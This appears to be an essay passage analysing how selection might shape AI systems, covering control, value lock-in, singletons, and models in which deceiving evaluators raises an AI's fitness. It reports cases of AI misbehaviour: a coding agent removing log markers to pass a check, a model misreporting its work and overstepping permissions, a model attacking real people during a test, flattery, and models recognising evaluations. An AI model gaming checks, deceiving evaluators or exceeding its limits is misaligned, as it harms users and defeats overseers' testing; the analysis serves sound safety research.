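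Direct control also has limits. Suppose inspectors make mistakes 10% of the time and cut the reproduction of AIs they judge selfish. Real helpfulness wins only if the cut is between about 12% and 56%. With a smaller cut, selfish AIs still reproduce more, and with a larger one, faking helpfulness works better than risking being misjudged. If control ends and people then support AIs indiscriminately, the ratio of helpful to selfish AIs could fall to about 8% of its previous value within one human generation, assuming that helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% and that 50 AI generations pass in that time.

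These numbers are not forecasts, and Lo and Zhao say the quantities behind them are hard to estimate. Their model does supply a reason, missing from Millidge's argument, for selection to favour AIs that help people in particular. But that reason holds only while AIs need something from people and people are careful about who receives it.

### People and AI as one unit of selection

People and AIs would have a more lasting common interest if neither could reproduce without the other. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that this could happen quite easily. An evolutionary transition in individuality occurs when things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole. For example, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cells that make up plants and animals.

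For selection to act on a person and an AI as a pair, pairs must differ, leave descendants and pass on their features. Children already inherit their parents' genes, and Rainey suggests that society could make them inherit the AI's features too by requiring parents to copy the contents of their AI devices onto their children's devices. If some combinations of person and AI led to more surviving children than others, those combinations would spread. Over time, each partner might come to depend more on the other, until the pair no longer needed the rule.

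An experiment with bacteria shows how a rule imposed from outside can create selection on groups. Rainey's colleagues put a mixture of red and green bacteria, which looked yellow when evenly balanced, into 60 small wells. Every two days they chose 30 of these communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but both colours survived when they chose the communities closest to yellow.

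Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls the inclusion of AI "autogenic", meaning that a lineage would have produced the new component itself, since AI began as a human product. In most known transitions, separate organisms joined together. Today's large models don't reproduce independently, but they could still change which people have children. A new individual, however, would require either AI lineages that reproduced and formed lasting partnerships with people, or AIs that children reliably inherited from their parents.

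The family version seems a long way off. A company can update everyone's AI every few months, while a human generation takes 25 to 30 years. So a child's AI would resemble other customers' AIs more than the one the parents had used, leaving little inherited difference between families for selection to act on.

Rainey's example of businesses seems more plausible. Companies compete, but they seldom produce new companies that closely resemble them. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in an AI system, it could copy the system to a new place and recruit people there. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves most successfully. These companies might hire and keep the people who best followed the AI's decisions.

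Becoming part of a larger individual wouldn't guarantee people a good position in it. When two microbes formed the complex cell, the descendants of one became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy but have lost most of their genes and independence. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar role, even though they created the AI. Michael Hochberg, his co-author on an earlier article, is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because past transitions also produced more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the cell as a whole, but people would presumably also care how much freedom they kept.

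## The case that exact copying and fixed goals would end selection

Rainey's self-copying businesses could evolve only if each new business closely resembled the one it came from, and today's companies seldom resemble their predecessors that closely. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used companies as an example of things that compete and multiply without evolving much. His other example was microscopic machines, which might copy themselves so exactly that selection would have almost no variation to act on. If people could copy digital minds just as exactly, they might be able to stop AI from evolving at all.

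### Too loose and too exact

Perry Metzger had written that selection pressure exists wherever competitors have limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that the useful question was how much pressure there is, and whether it could build up over many generations.

Bankruptcy removes badly run companies, so the survivors are better run than average. But this improvement accumulates only if later companies inherit the survivors' strengths. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who can't be copied when it creates a subsidiary. If each new company kept half of what made its parent unusual, only a sixteenth would be left after four generations. DNA changes at about one letter in 100 million per generation, so a useful gene lasts long enough for other genes to evolve that depend on it. Yudkowsky concluded that human design explains most of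 the elaborate features of companies and bankruptcy explains very little.

An AI that ran a company could divide in two. This would remove Yudkowsky's obstacle for companies but might put them in the same position as his microscopic machines.

These machines would carry digital instructions for building more of themselves. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed encrypting the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. A damaged copy would then fail completely instead of working slightly differently. Each machine would also pass on the original instructions, so most faults in its body wouldn't reach its grandchildren.

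Some faults might still spread. A robot arm that fails to attach a certain atom might build other arms that fail in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines a lucky fault of this kind that cuts the time needed to make a copy from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The faulty machines would need 100 million generations, or about 3,200 years of non-stop copying, to double in number relative to the rest. But the visible universe contains only enough atoms for about 270 doublings, starting from one. After that, evolution could continue only if machines kept dying and making room for new ones.

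Yudkowsky asked whether such machines could evolve complex adaptations, and he didn't think the answer made them safe. He feared they might consume the whole Earth and then stay the same forever.

A commenter on the essay added that a disaster might need only one step of selection. If the machines multiply until a separate circuit stops them, a mutant with a broken circuit will keep multiplying, and such a mutant could arise much more easily than a complex trait like an eye.

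The same commenter noted that selection can also act on differences that exist at the start. Suppose one AI in a million makes 10% more copies per generation than the others, and every copy is exact. Its descendants will be half the population after about 145 generations. Exact copying makes this outcome more certain, because none of the descendants lose the advantage. Selection ends only once the fastest-copying type has replaced the others. Anyone hoping to use exact copying to protect human values would therefore have to choose the initial AIs carefully.

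### How error correction works

Copy fidelity is the share of copies that are exact, or how close a copy is to its original. Engineers can make it almost perfect by keeping several copies and comparing them.

Imagine a file of a billion bits, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping during a year. A single copy will contain about a million errors by the end of the year. With three copies, a computer can go through them bit by bit and keep whichever value appears at least twice. If p is the chance that one bit flips, the majority is wrong with probability:

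3p²(1 − p) + p³

This comes to about 3 in a million, and it falls quickly with more copies:

| Copies compared | Expected wrong bits after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.03 |

With seven copies, the whole file has about a 97% chance of being perfect. The computer then replaces all seven with the corrected version and starts again. Practical systems use codes that need less storage, but these codes also rely on extra information to detect and repair mistakes.

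The repairs have to be regular. If nobody compared the seven copies for 1,000 years, the majority would be wrong for about 35% of the bits. The errors also have to be independent. If someone alters the file before making the seven copies, or sends the same update to all of them, the comparison will preserve the alteration. Error correction therefore protects well against accidents but does little about deliberate changes by people who control the copies.

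### When copying is too poor

At the other extreme, replicators can make so many copying mistakes that selection can't preserve anything complicated. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, the error threshold, in 1971.

Let μ be the chance of an error in each symbol of a sequence, L the number of symbols, and s the number of copies the best sequence makes for each copy made by an average competitor. The chance that a copy is exact is (1 − μ)^L. In the simplest model, the best sequence can hold its place only if:

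(1 − μ)^L × s > 1, or approximately L < ln s / μ

If copying introduces one error per 1,000 symbols and the best sequence makes twice as many copies as its competitors, that sequence can be about 690 symbols long. Errors ruin a longer one faster than selection can spread it. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 100 to 1,000 symbols for molecules that copy themselves without proofreading. The limit isn't always this sharp. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* describes some models in which fitness declines gradually as errors become more common.

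The threshold creates a puzzle about the origin of life. Early molecules needed enzymes to correct their copying errors, but a sequence long enough to encode those enzymes was too long to survive without them. Software avoids the puzzle because engineers can supply error correction from outside.

The biologist Steven Frank treats both extremes as parts of one problem in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011). He explains that selection can shape a feature only to the extent that it adds information faster than faulty copying destroys it. In a simple case, harmful variants settle at a share of the population equal to the error rate divided by the disadvantage they cause. If one copy in 1,000 acquires a fault that reduces its offspring by 10%, about 1% of the population will have the fault. If only one copy in a billion acquires it, the share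 falls to one in 100 million, and beneficial changes become just as rare.

Evolution therefore works best when copying is accurate enough to preserve improvements but still makes enough errors to produce them. Selection doesn't necessarily keep replicators in that range.

### Selection for better copying

In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied how mutation rates evolve in Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his test. The programs adapted best over thousands of generations with about 4.6 mutations per copy. But when the mutation rate could itself evolve, it fell to less than a hundredth of that, and the programs ended up much less fit.

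Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so an accurate copier has more healthy offspring straight away. The benefits of a rare improvement may come too late to matter. Clune and colleagues ran 50 contests between programs with the mutation rate that was best in the long term and otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs won every contest in fewer than 40 generations.

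*Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* suggests that a changing environment could favor higher mutation rates, since a badly adapted population has more to gain from mutations. But when Clune and colleagues tried changing environments in Avida, the rates still fell too low. Near-optimal rates evolved only in a simpler system where programs could improve without first getting much worse.

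Living things can't reduce their mutation rates to zero, because proofreading takes time and energy and because the benefit of further accuracy eventually becomes too small for selection to favor it. A program may have no such limit, unless errors come from outside. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Google in which self-copying programs arose from random code while the system kept changing bytes at random. The programs couldn't prevent these changes, but compact copiers that often still worked after being damaged replaced the fragile ones that had appeared first.

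### What happened when language models were the replicators

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are stored in a file. A model that reproduces only through exact copies of this file can multiply but can't evolve, because the copies are identical. Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life, investigated less exact kinds of reproduction in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). Most of the experiments used tiny models in a closed test environment. Each model wrote out an inherited text that determined what its offspring would be like, and mistakes in the text served as mutations.

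Hintze began one experiment with a deliberately poor copier. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, or about 1.3 of the 24 it could produce, barely enough to replace it. In the first few generations, about 10 of the population of 100 could reproduce. Then two mutations that improved copying spread, and after 16 generations 92% of offspring were exact copies.

In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents by how fast they copied themselves. One mutant was very fast because it skipped most of the work needed to produce a functioning offspring. It filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population was extinct by generation 18. In an open environment, the mutant's line would have died out and its competitors would have carried on. It won because Hintze's rule, like Ofria's test, measured the wrong thing, in this case copying speed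 regardless of whether the offspring could reproduce.

Hintze also followed single lineages to see what happened to text that had no effect on which offspring survived. One lineage carried a short story. After 300 steps it had shrunk from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, and its meaning had drifted steadily from the original. Another carried 100 facts, of which 26 changed in 300 steps. At that rate, half would have changed after about 700 steps. A third lineage was selected for how well it played a simple block-catching game. It played perfectly after 107 steps, but by then parts of its copying machinery had deteriorated.

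A value that did not affect how many copies an AI left might decay in the same way. It could last if selection favoured it or if copying were exact, but neither good intentions at the start nor the value's importance to people would preserve it.

Hintze then let models inherit their weights directly, with small random changes, and selected them for the same game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Average accuracy among models that could still reproduce rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage to the copying process built up faster than selection could remove it.

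Twelve populations at that rate stopped changing instead. In each, a mutation had switched off all further mutation, and the variant that carried it took over because none of its offspring had new defects. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations in that experiment died out.

The frozen populations are good evidence that selection can end itself, but weaker evidence about large models, since randomly changing weights is an inefficient way to improve any neural network. When Hintze had a small commercial-style model, Qwen3-0.6B, teach a successor, the successor copied the inherited text almost exactly. But it recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on standard tests, so most of the parent's knowledge was lost in one generation.

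### Keeping values fixed on purpose

A population that stops changing by accident preserves whatever it contains at the time, and people might prefer to choose what is preserved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This would be lock-in, a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time.

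Rulers and religious founders have often wanted something similar, but they died and their successors reinterpreted their instructions. A written constitution can't anticipate every case. An AI that understood what the founders wanted could apply their values to new cases. Error correction could keep that AI intact, and copies stored in distant places could survive if one site burned down.

In today's language models, any goals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behaviour, so further training can change both. Storage would almost be enough to keep an AI's goals fixed if the AI kept them in a separate file that learning never altered. Without such a file, an institution that wanted fixed values would have to check its working AIs against the stored version, or regularly replace them with fresh copies.

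Shulman had described such a method for uploaded human minds. A group could test one saved mind exhaustively, including in staged situations, and copy all its workers from it. The workers would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences changed their values.

Deleting the workers every month also deletes what they learned that month. The group could have each worker leave notes for the next one, but the notes would then become a second kind of inheritance. Error correction would preserve their wording, but they could still gradually change how the workers behaved.

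Even a perfectly preserved AI needs protection from rivals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opponents could disrupt a sufficiently stable institution, so it would also need enough power to defeat any opponent.

### A single power that could control selection

Bostrom wanted a dominant power for a different purpose, to stop competition from eliminating minds that spend time on things like music and friendship.

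He thought that preventing their harder-working competitors from arising was a "non-starter" on its own. Some people would already be willing to give up leisure and make many copies of themselves, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them. He preferred to change which minds succeed. For example, a government could tax minds that hand over their mental functions to specialised software and subsidise those that remain whole. The more efficient minds could still do useful work, as long as they didn't take over the resources the others needed.

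But a country that did this alone would become less productive than its rivals, so selection would resume between countries. Bostrom therefore thought that only a singleton, which has no rivals, could succeed. According to *What is a Singleton?* (2006), a singleton could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a lasting alliance of states and even a shared moral code, if it could enforce itself.

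Bostrom thinks a singleton could allow a great deal of experimentation, because it could intervene later if something went wrong. This makes a singleton more attractive than exact copying alone, which would stop good changes as well as bad ones.

If the singleton's founders had mistaken values, those values could persist, because no competitor could show that another way worked better and no outside power could force a change. A world that had locked in its dominant values in 1700 might still have slavery. Hanson complains that today's shared culture has too few alternatives left to reveal its mistakes, and that complaint would apply much more strongly to a permanent world order.

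A singleton that could prevent every internal threat could also prevent reform. Elections might help if the losing side really had to give up control, but a constitution strong enough to survive for millions of years would presumably include some things voters could not change. Whoever chose them would have a strong reason to include their own position. Bostrom's argument shows why a singleton might be necessary if competition would otherwise destroy what people value, but it gives little assurance that the singleton people actually got would be better than the competition.

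### How variation could return

Bostrom doubted that exact copying would prevent new variants even within a single society. He accepted that error checking could eliminate random mutations, but minds might still change as they learned, acquired new abilities or exchanged parts with one another. Preventing these changes might require a "fossilized world" that forbade experiment and improvement.

Developers already change AI in several of these ways when they retrain models, fine-tune them for particular jobs, and give them memories and tools. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, selection acted on the agents' written instructions even though the weights were copied perfectly.

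Developers also have good reason to keep changing their models, because customers want better ones and would soon leave a company that froze its model for one that didn't. AIs that design their own successors would add another source of variation. The mutation-free programs in Clune's experiments won because random changes are mostly harmful, but planned and tested changes may be mostly useful, in which case selection for exact copying could be much weaker.

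Hintze raises a possibility that the experiments didn't test, in which a model copies its weights exactly and the copy then learns from inherited material that varies from copy to copy. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" and doesn't count it as Darwinian evolution. Under Lewontin's three conditions, though, it would be evolution by natural selection, whatever the source of the variation, if the differences lasted and affected how many copies each model left.

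Variation alone would not refute Yudkowsky. He argues that selection also requires differences to persist for many generations and keep affecting reproduction. If each major update wiped out most of what earlier versions had learned, AIs would resemble companies as he describes them. Selection might then have little effect, because exact copying of weights produces too little variation and redesigns erase most of what was inherited, with few changes between these extremes.

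### What would settle it

Researchers could test this by tracking deployed AIs, along with their instructions, memories and tools, and recording which version each came from. They would need to measure how much of a change survives after, say, ten rounds of copying and updating, and whether AIs with that change leave more copies. If most changes disappear at the next update, selection has little to accumulate, and Yudkowsky's argument holds for these systems. If changes last and predict which AIs leave more copies, copying the weights exactly is not enough to stop evolution.

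To test lock-in, researchers could instead give many copies of one AI different experiences, restore them from the saved version while letting them keep their notes, and check whether their choices return to what they were. They would have to repeat this many times, with some people trying to corrupt the notes or the saved version. A failure within a few months would count heavily against plans to preserve values for millions of years. A success would be harder to interpret, because no experiment can last long enough to include everything that might go wrong.

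## What decides which AIs are copied

Even a change that survives every update to an AI affects selection only if it influences which AIs people keep running and copying. Hendrycks expects competition between firms to drive that choice, while Boudry expects developers and customers to make it more sensibly. Either way, the choice depends on what the people making it can observe. A company that keeps whichever version scores best on an honesty test is selecting for high scores, which an AI can also get without being honest.

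### AIs that propose their own successors

In Harris's model, AIs design their successors and people only allot the computing power. The possible programs form an endless branching tree, in which each program has some probability of proposing each of the programs directly below it and can never propose one above it. In genetics a later mutation can reverse an earlier one, but an AI that has thoroughly redesigned itself is very unlikely to return to an earlier design.

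A program's fitness is the computing power people allot to its descendants. A program that does well today may have poor successors, so Harris measures success over the long run. Give one unit of computing power to a program, and let Z(s) be the total its descendants have after s generations. The program's lineage exponent is:

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

This is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation. It equals the geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness of the program's descendants.

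Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.0. Program B has a fitness of 1.0, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. A's lineage is larger for three generations, but B's overtakes it in the fourth and keeps pulling ahead. The lineage exponent is 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B. Someone who compared only the two original programs would wrongly expect A's lineage to end up larger.

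The statistician R. A. Fisher proved that selection raises average fitness when all copies are exact. The rise in one generation equals the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. If half of a population has a fitness of 1.2 and half has 0.8, selection raises the average from 1.00 to 1.04. But if every successor is 10% less fit than its parent, the average falls to about 0.94. Harris's simplest example is a tree with no branches, in which each program has only one possible successor. There are no alternatives to select among, so fitness can fall to zero.

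Harris admits that it seems odd for an intelligent designer to produce worse successors, but notes that a weaker version could be a step towards a better one. An AI may also produce worse successors because people reward it for a skill such as answering medical questions, which is different from the skill of designing good AIs.

Locking, as Harris calls it, prevents permanent losses of this kind. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, however small, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. A bad redesign then can't destroy what an earlier program achieved. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness will approach the highest level that any reachable program can attain or approach. Under a weaker rule, which only requires each program to have some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself,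 average fitness may fluctuate forever.

Locking also brings back the stagnation that Yudkowsky expected from exact copying. When fitness has an upper limit, locked copies eventually replace almost all the AIs that still redesign themselves.

High fitness also does not guarantee a good outcome for people. If a single badly designed AI could cause a catastrophe, people would be at risk even when nearly all the others had reached maximum fitness.

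### When deceiving the judges pays

Harris then divides fitness into two parts, one from an AI's real ability and the other from deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that fitness is the sum of these parts and that ability and deception evolve independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts rise to their maximum. Selection doesn't favor one at the expense of the other, because an AI with both gets the most computing power.

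Suppose two AI designs are equally able, and ability gives each a fitness of 1.0. One also deceives its evaluators, which adds 0.1 to its fitness. If the designs start out equally common, the deceptive one will outnumber the other by 1.1^25, or about 10.8 to 1, after 25 generations. Even if it were 5% less able, it would outnumber the other by about 3.4 to 1 by then.

If people detect and delete one in eleven deceptive AIs in each generation, the deceptive design loses this advantage and grows no faster than the honest one. But the same policy favours the forms of deception that are hardest to detect.

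Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, so that AIs would gain nothing by misleading a human judge. He concedes that AIs might still exploit flaws in the task. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the log markers the check relied on. Objective tests are also hardest to write for qualities such as the honesty of advice, where deception matters most.

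The AIs in the model don't communicate, merge their code or adapt to how people behave, though developers already merge real AI models. The model is most useful for showing that a breeder who fully controls computing power can still breed deception without wanting to if deception affects the breeder's judgement.

### Faster search for the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao ask how much faster evolution becomes when the things that evolve can learn and experiment. In each generation of their model, individuals choose between two actions. Only one of the actions works, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If action a works with probability p, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has a share p of its members choosing a. A lineage that always put everyone on the likelier action would eventually die out. The growth that a lineage loses per generation by having a share f choose a instead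 is:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In the paper's main example, the environment changes so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still behave in the old way.

Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour never changes, so the population adapts only as the well-adapted minority multiplies. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and passing the improvement on. Under agent-directed evolution, the others first create one or more variants of themselves, each closing a random part of the gap, up to half. They keep the variant that an evaluator judges best, then learn as they do under Lamarckian evolution.

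The table gives the average number of generations before the growth loss falls to a given share of its original size.

| Type of evolution | 10% left | 1% left | 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, five variants | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mostly because the well-adapted minority starts so small that it needs roughly 114 generations to become half the population. Learning isn't always faster, though. If it closed only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution would take 223 generations to cut the loss to 1%. In this example, learning has to close more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation to guarantee that it is faster in the long run.

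All these figures assume that the evaluator's target is the right behaviour. Suppose the target is 0.55 when the best value is 0.60. The agents approach 0.55 as fast as they would have approached 0.60, and their measured performance keeps improving. Creating more variants gets them to 0.55 sooner but doesn't correct the error of 0.05.

Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because the minority that still behaves correctly grows slightly faster. Correction takes longer when the evaluator's error is smaller, because the minority's advantage is smaller too. With a target of 0.55, the minority would need about 1,800 generations to become half the population. With a target of 0.50, which is a larger error, it would need about 460.

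This correction works only if real results determine which AIs multiply. It fails if a developer uses the same faulty test to guide improvements and to decide which AIs to keep. In this model, "correct" behaviour is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, and in an open environment that might be something people would hate.

### A model that OpenAI rejected

Developers sometimes reject a capable model because of how it behaves. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

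Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* gives the reasons in more detail. Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking users for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Here a breeder is selecting against the kind of trait that worries Hendrycks. OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products and competes with Anthropic for programmers. So competition didn't force the company to release the model, at least this time.

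OpenAI's decision to reject one model is weaker evidence about where AI is heading, because the methods that produced that model may well produce the next. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Astra had become less lazy. If the training that makes models persistent also makes them overstep, a company that wants persistent models will keep producing the fault and having to weed it out. The decision would be stronger evidence if later OpenAI models did better on the same tests while remaining as persistent.

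A company can also run many copies of a model without releasing it. Mint reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. Deciding whether to release a model comes too late to prevent such incidents, though OpenAI has also paused training on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

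### Tests that models recognise

Breeders can select only on what they see, and AIs increasingly recognise when they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The rates used to be much lower. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. The scenarios may have differed, so these figures don't give a precise trend.

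How much this limits selection depends on whether models act on their suspicions. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Suppose such a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks. If it never suspected a test, it would have a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving. If it suspected 96 of them, only the other four would be informative, and its chance would rise to 81%.

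The evidence doesn't show that the worst case is typical. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It cites another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

Anthropic's own figures are more worrying, but hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses an audit in which investigators looked at the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which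 direction.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

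Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to think the situation is not real. Breeders still have good reason to reject a model that fails a test, but a pass is a weaker reason to keep one. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test too often.

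More realistic tests help up to a point. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary tasks in a simulated coding environment they had built, even the best model could tell the results from records of real use only 62% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. But models easily recognised tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Such tasks are rare in real use, so they look suspicious however good the simulation is. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if a model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, since its behaviour in the test would still be representative.

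Developers may have bred models to recognise tests, much as Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his, or the ability may simply come with general competence. *A Calibrated Instrument* supports the second explanation by reporting that larger models recognise tests more often. To find out, developers could compare equally capable candidate versions and see whether those that recognise tests more often are more likely to be released. They could also suppress the recognition inside a model, as researchers have done in at least one experiment, and measure how much its behaviour changes.

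### Users who kept a model running

Users also influence which AIs survive. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it excessively flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI later explained that it had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but trials with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released it.

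This is fairly good evidence that user approval can favour a trait that neither the company nor most users would have asked for. Approval influenced both how OpenAI trained the new version and its decision to release that version in place of the old one. In the Price equation, the training belongs in the transmission term and the choice between versions in the selection term. We can't tell how much each contributed to the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI, acting as a breeder, was able to reverse the result because the flattery was too obvious to miss, but it might not have removed a milder form.

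When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the loss as the death of a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, and soon afterwards made GPT-5 warmer. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people.

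The campaign probably gave GPT-4o about six more months of wide use and may have passed some of the model's warmth on to its successor. That looks like selection, but it is one case, and people had several reasons to protest. Some loved the model's personality, while others had built their work around it or disliked losing a choice without warning. OpenAI could investigate these reasons by comparing how much returning users had relied on GPT-4o for emotional support and for ordinary work. The company eventually removed the model while some people still wanted it, which also fits the domestication view.

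Users' affection for a model would matter more if the company couldn't overrule them. People who loved an open-weight model could keep running and sharing it, whatever its developer decided.

### Personas that users spread

Users have sometimes spread a personality without copying any model. In September 2025, Adele Lopez described on LessWrong a type of persona that had appeared in long conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. These personas often talked about consciousness, spirals and a special bond with the user. Some users came to believe they had awakened a new being and posted its messages online.

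Lopez reported that some of these posts contained "seeds", prompts intended to bring out a similar persona in other people's chats. Others contained "spores", texts meant to preserve a particular persona so that somebody could restore it later. The replicator here is the text together with the persona it tends to produce. It needs a chatbot to express it and a person to post it, and in principle it can move to another company's model when the original model is withdrawn.

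Lopez called these personas parasitic, and the comparison is partly apt. A persona that persuades its user to post prompts will appear in more chats than one that doesn't, whether or not it helps the user. The persona doesn't need to plan this, and the user may be sincere.

Her reports are still weak evidence of selection, however. She collected cases that people had made public, so we don't know how many personas appeared and vanished without anyone posting them. We also don't know how many new personas each seed produced. The similarities could also come from the model. GPT-4o may have tended to talk about spirals with anyone who asked it about consciousness for long enough, in which case the personas would resemble each other even if none was copied from another.

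To separate these explanations, researchers could give each of several seeds to many fresh copies of the same model. Judges who don't know which seed was used would then compare the resulting personas. If personas from the same seed are no more alike than personas from different seeds, there is little inheritance. If they are more alike, researchers could let volunteers decide which messages to pass on and see whether certain features make a persona spread. The removal of GPT-4o is also a natural test, because if seeds drove the spread, the same personas should have kept appearing on other models afterwards.

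### Counting the versions nobody kept

For company models, the most important missing data are about the rejected versions. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates and rates how much each one flatters users, on a scale from 1 to 10. The candidates average 5.0, but the developer releases one that scores 5.6. It then trains 20 more from that model, and these average 5.2.

By the Price equation, the developer's choice of which models to copy raised flattery by 0.6, and retraining removed 0.4 of that. Outsiders who saw only the released models couldn't separate the two effects, so they might attribute a change to the developer's choice when training caused it, or the other way round.

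Even complete records wouldn't show that the developer, or the users in its trials, preferred flattery, because the most flattering candidate might also have been the best at programming. Developers could test this by making versions of one model that differed only in how much they flattered people, assigning users to them at random, and recording which version people were still using a month later. They could also ask the same users which version had given them better advice, and check the advice against what happened.

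## Whether selection reaches values or only behaviour

If people keep the chatbots that flatter them, the chatbots still running in five years will be ones that flatter, but they won't necessarily value flattery. A chatbot with a different aim might flatter people to stay in use, then pursue that aim once it could do so without being dropped.

Animals are a poor guide here, because they can't plan for their descendants. A mouse doesn't know that eating and mating will lead to more mice, so selection had to give it appetites for both directly. An agent that can plan needs no appetite for making copies of itself. If it wants to cover a moon with gardens, it can work out that it will first need energy, allies and many copies. An agent that wants to cover the moon with car parks will reach the same conclusion, and the two may behave identically until the competition is over. If they do, the covariance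 between their fitness and their values in the Price equation is zero, so selection leaves the mix of values unchanged.

### Competing now, choosing later

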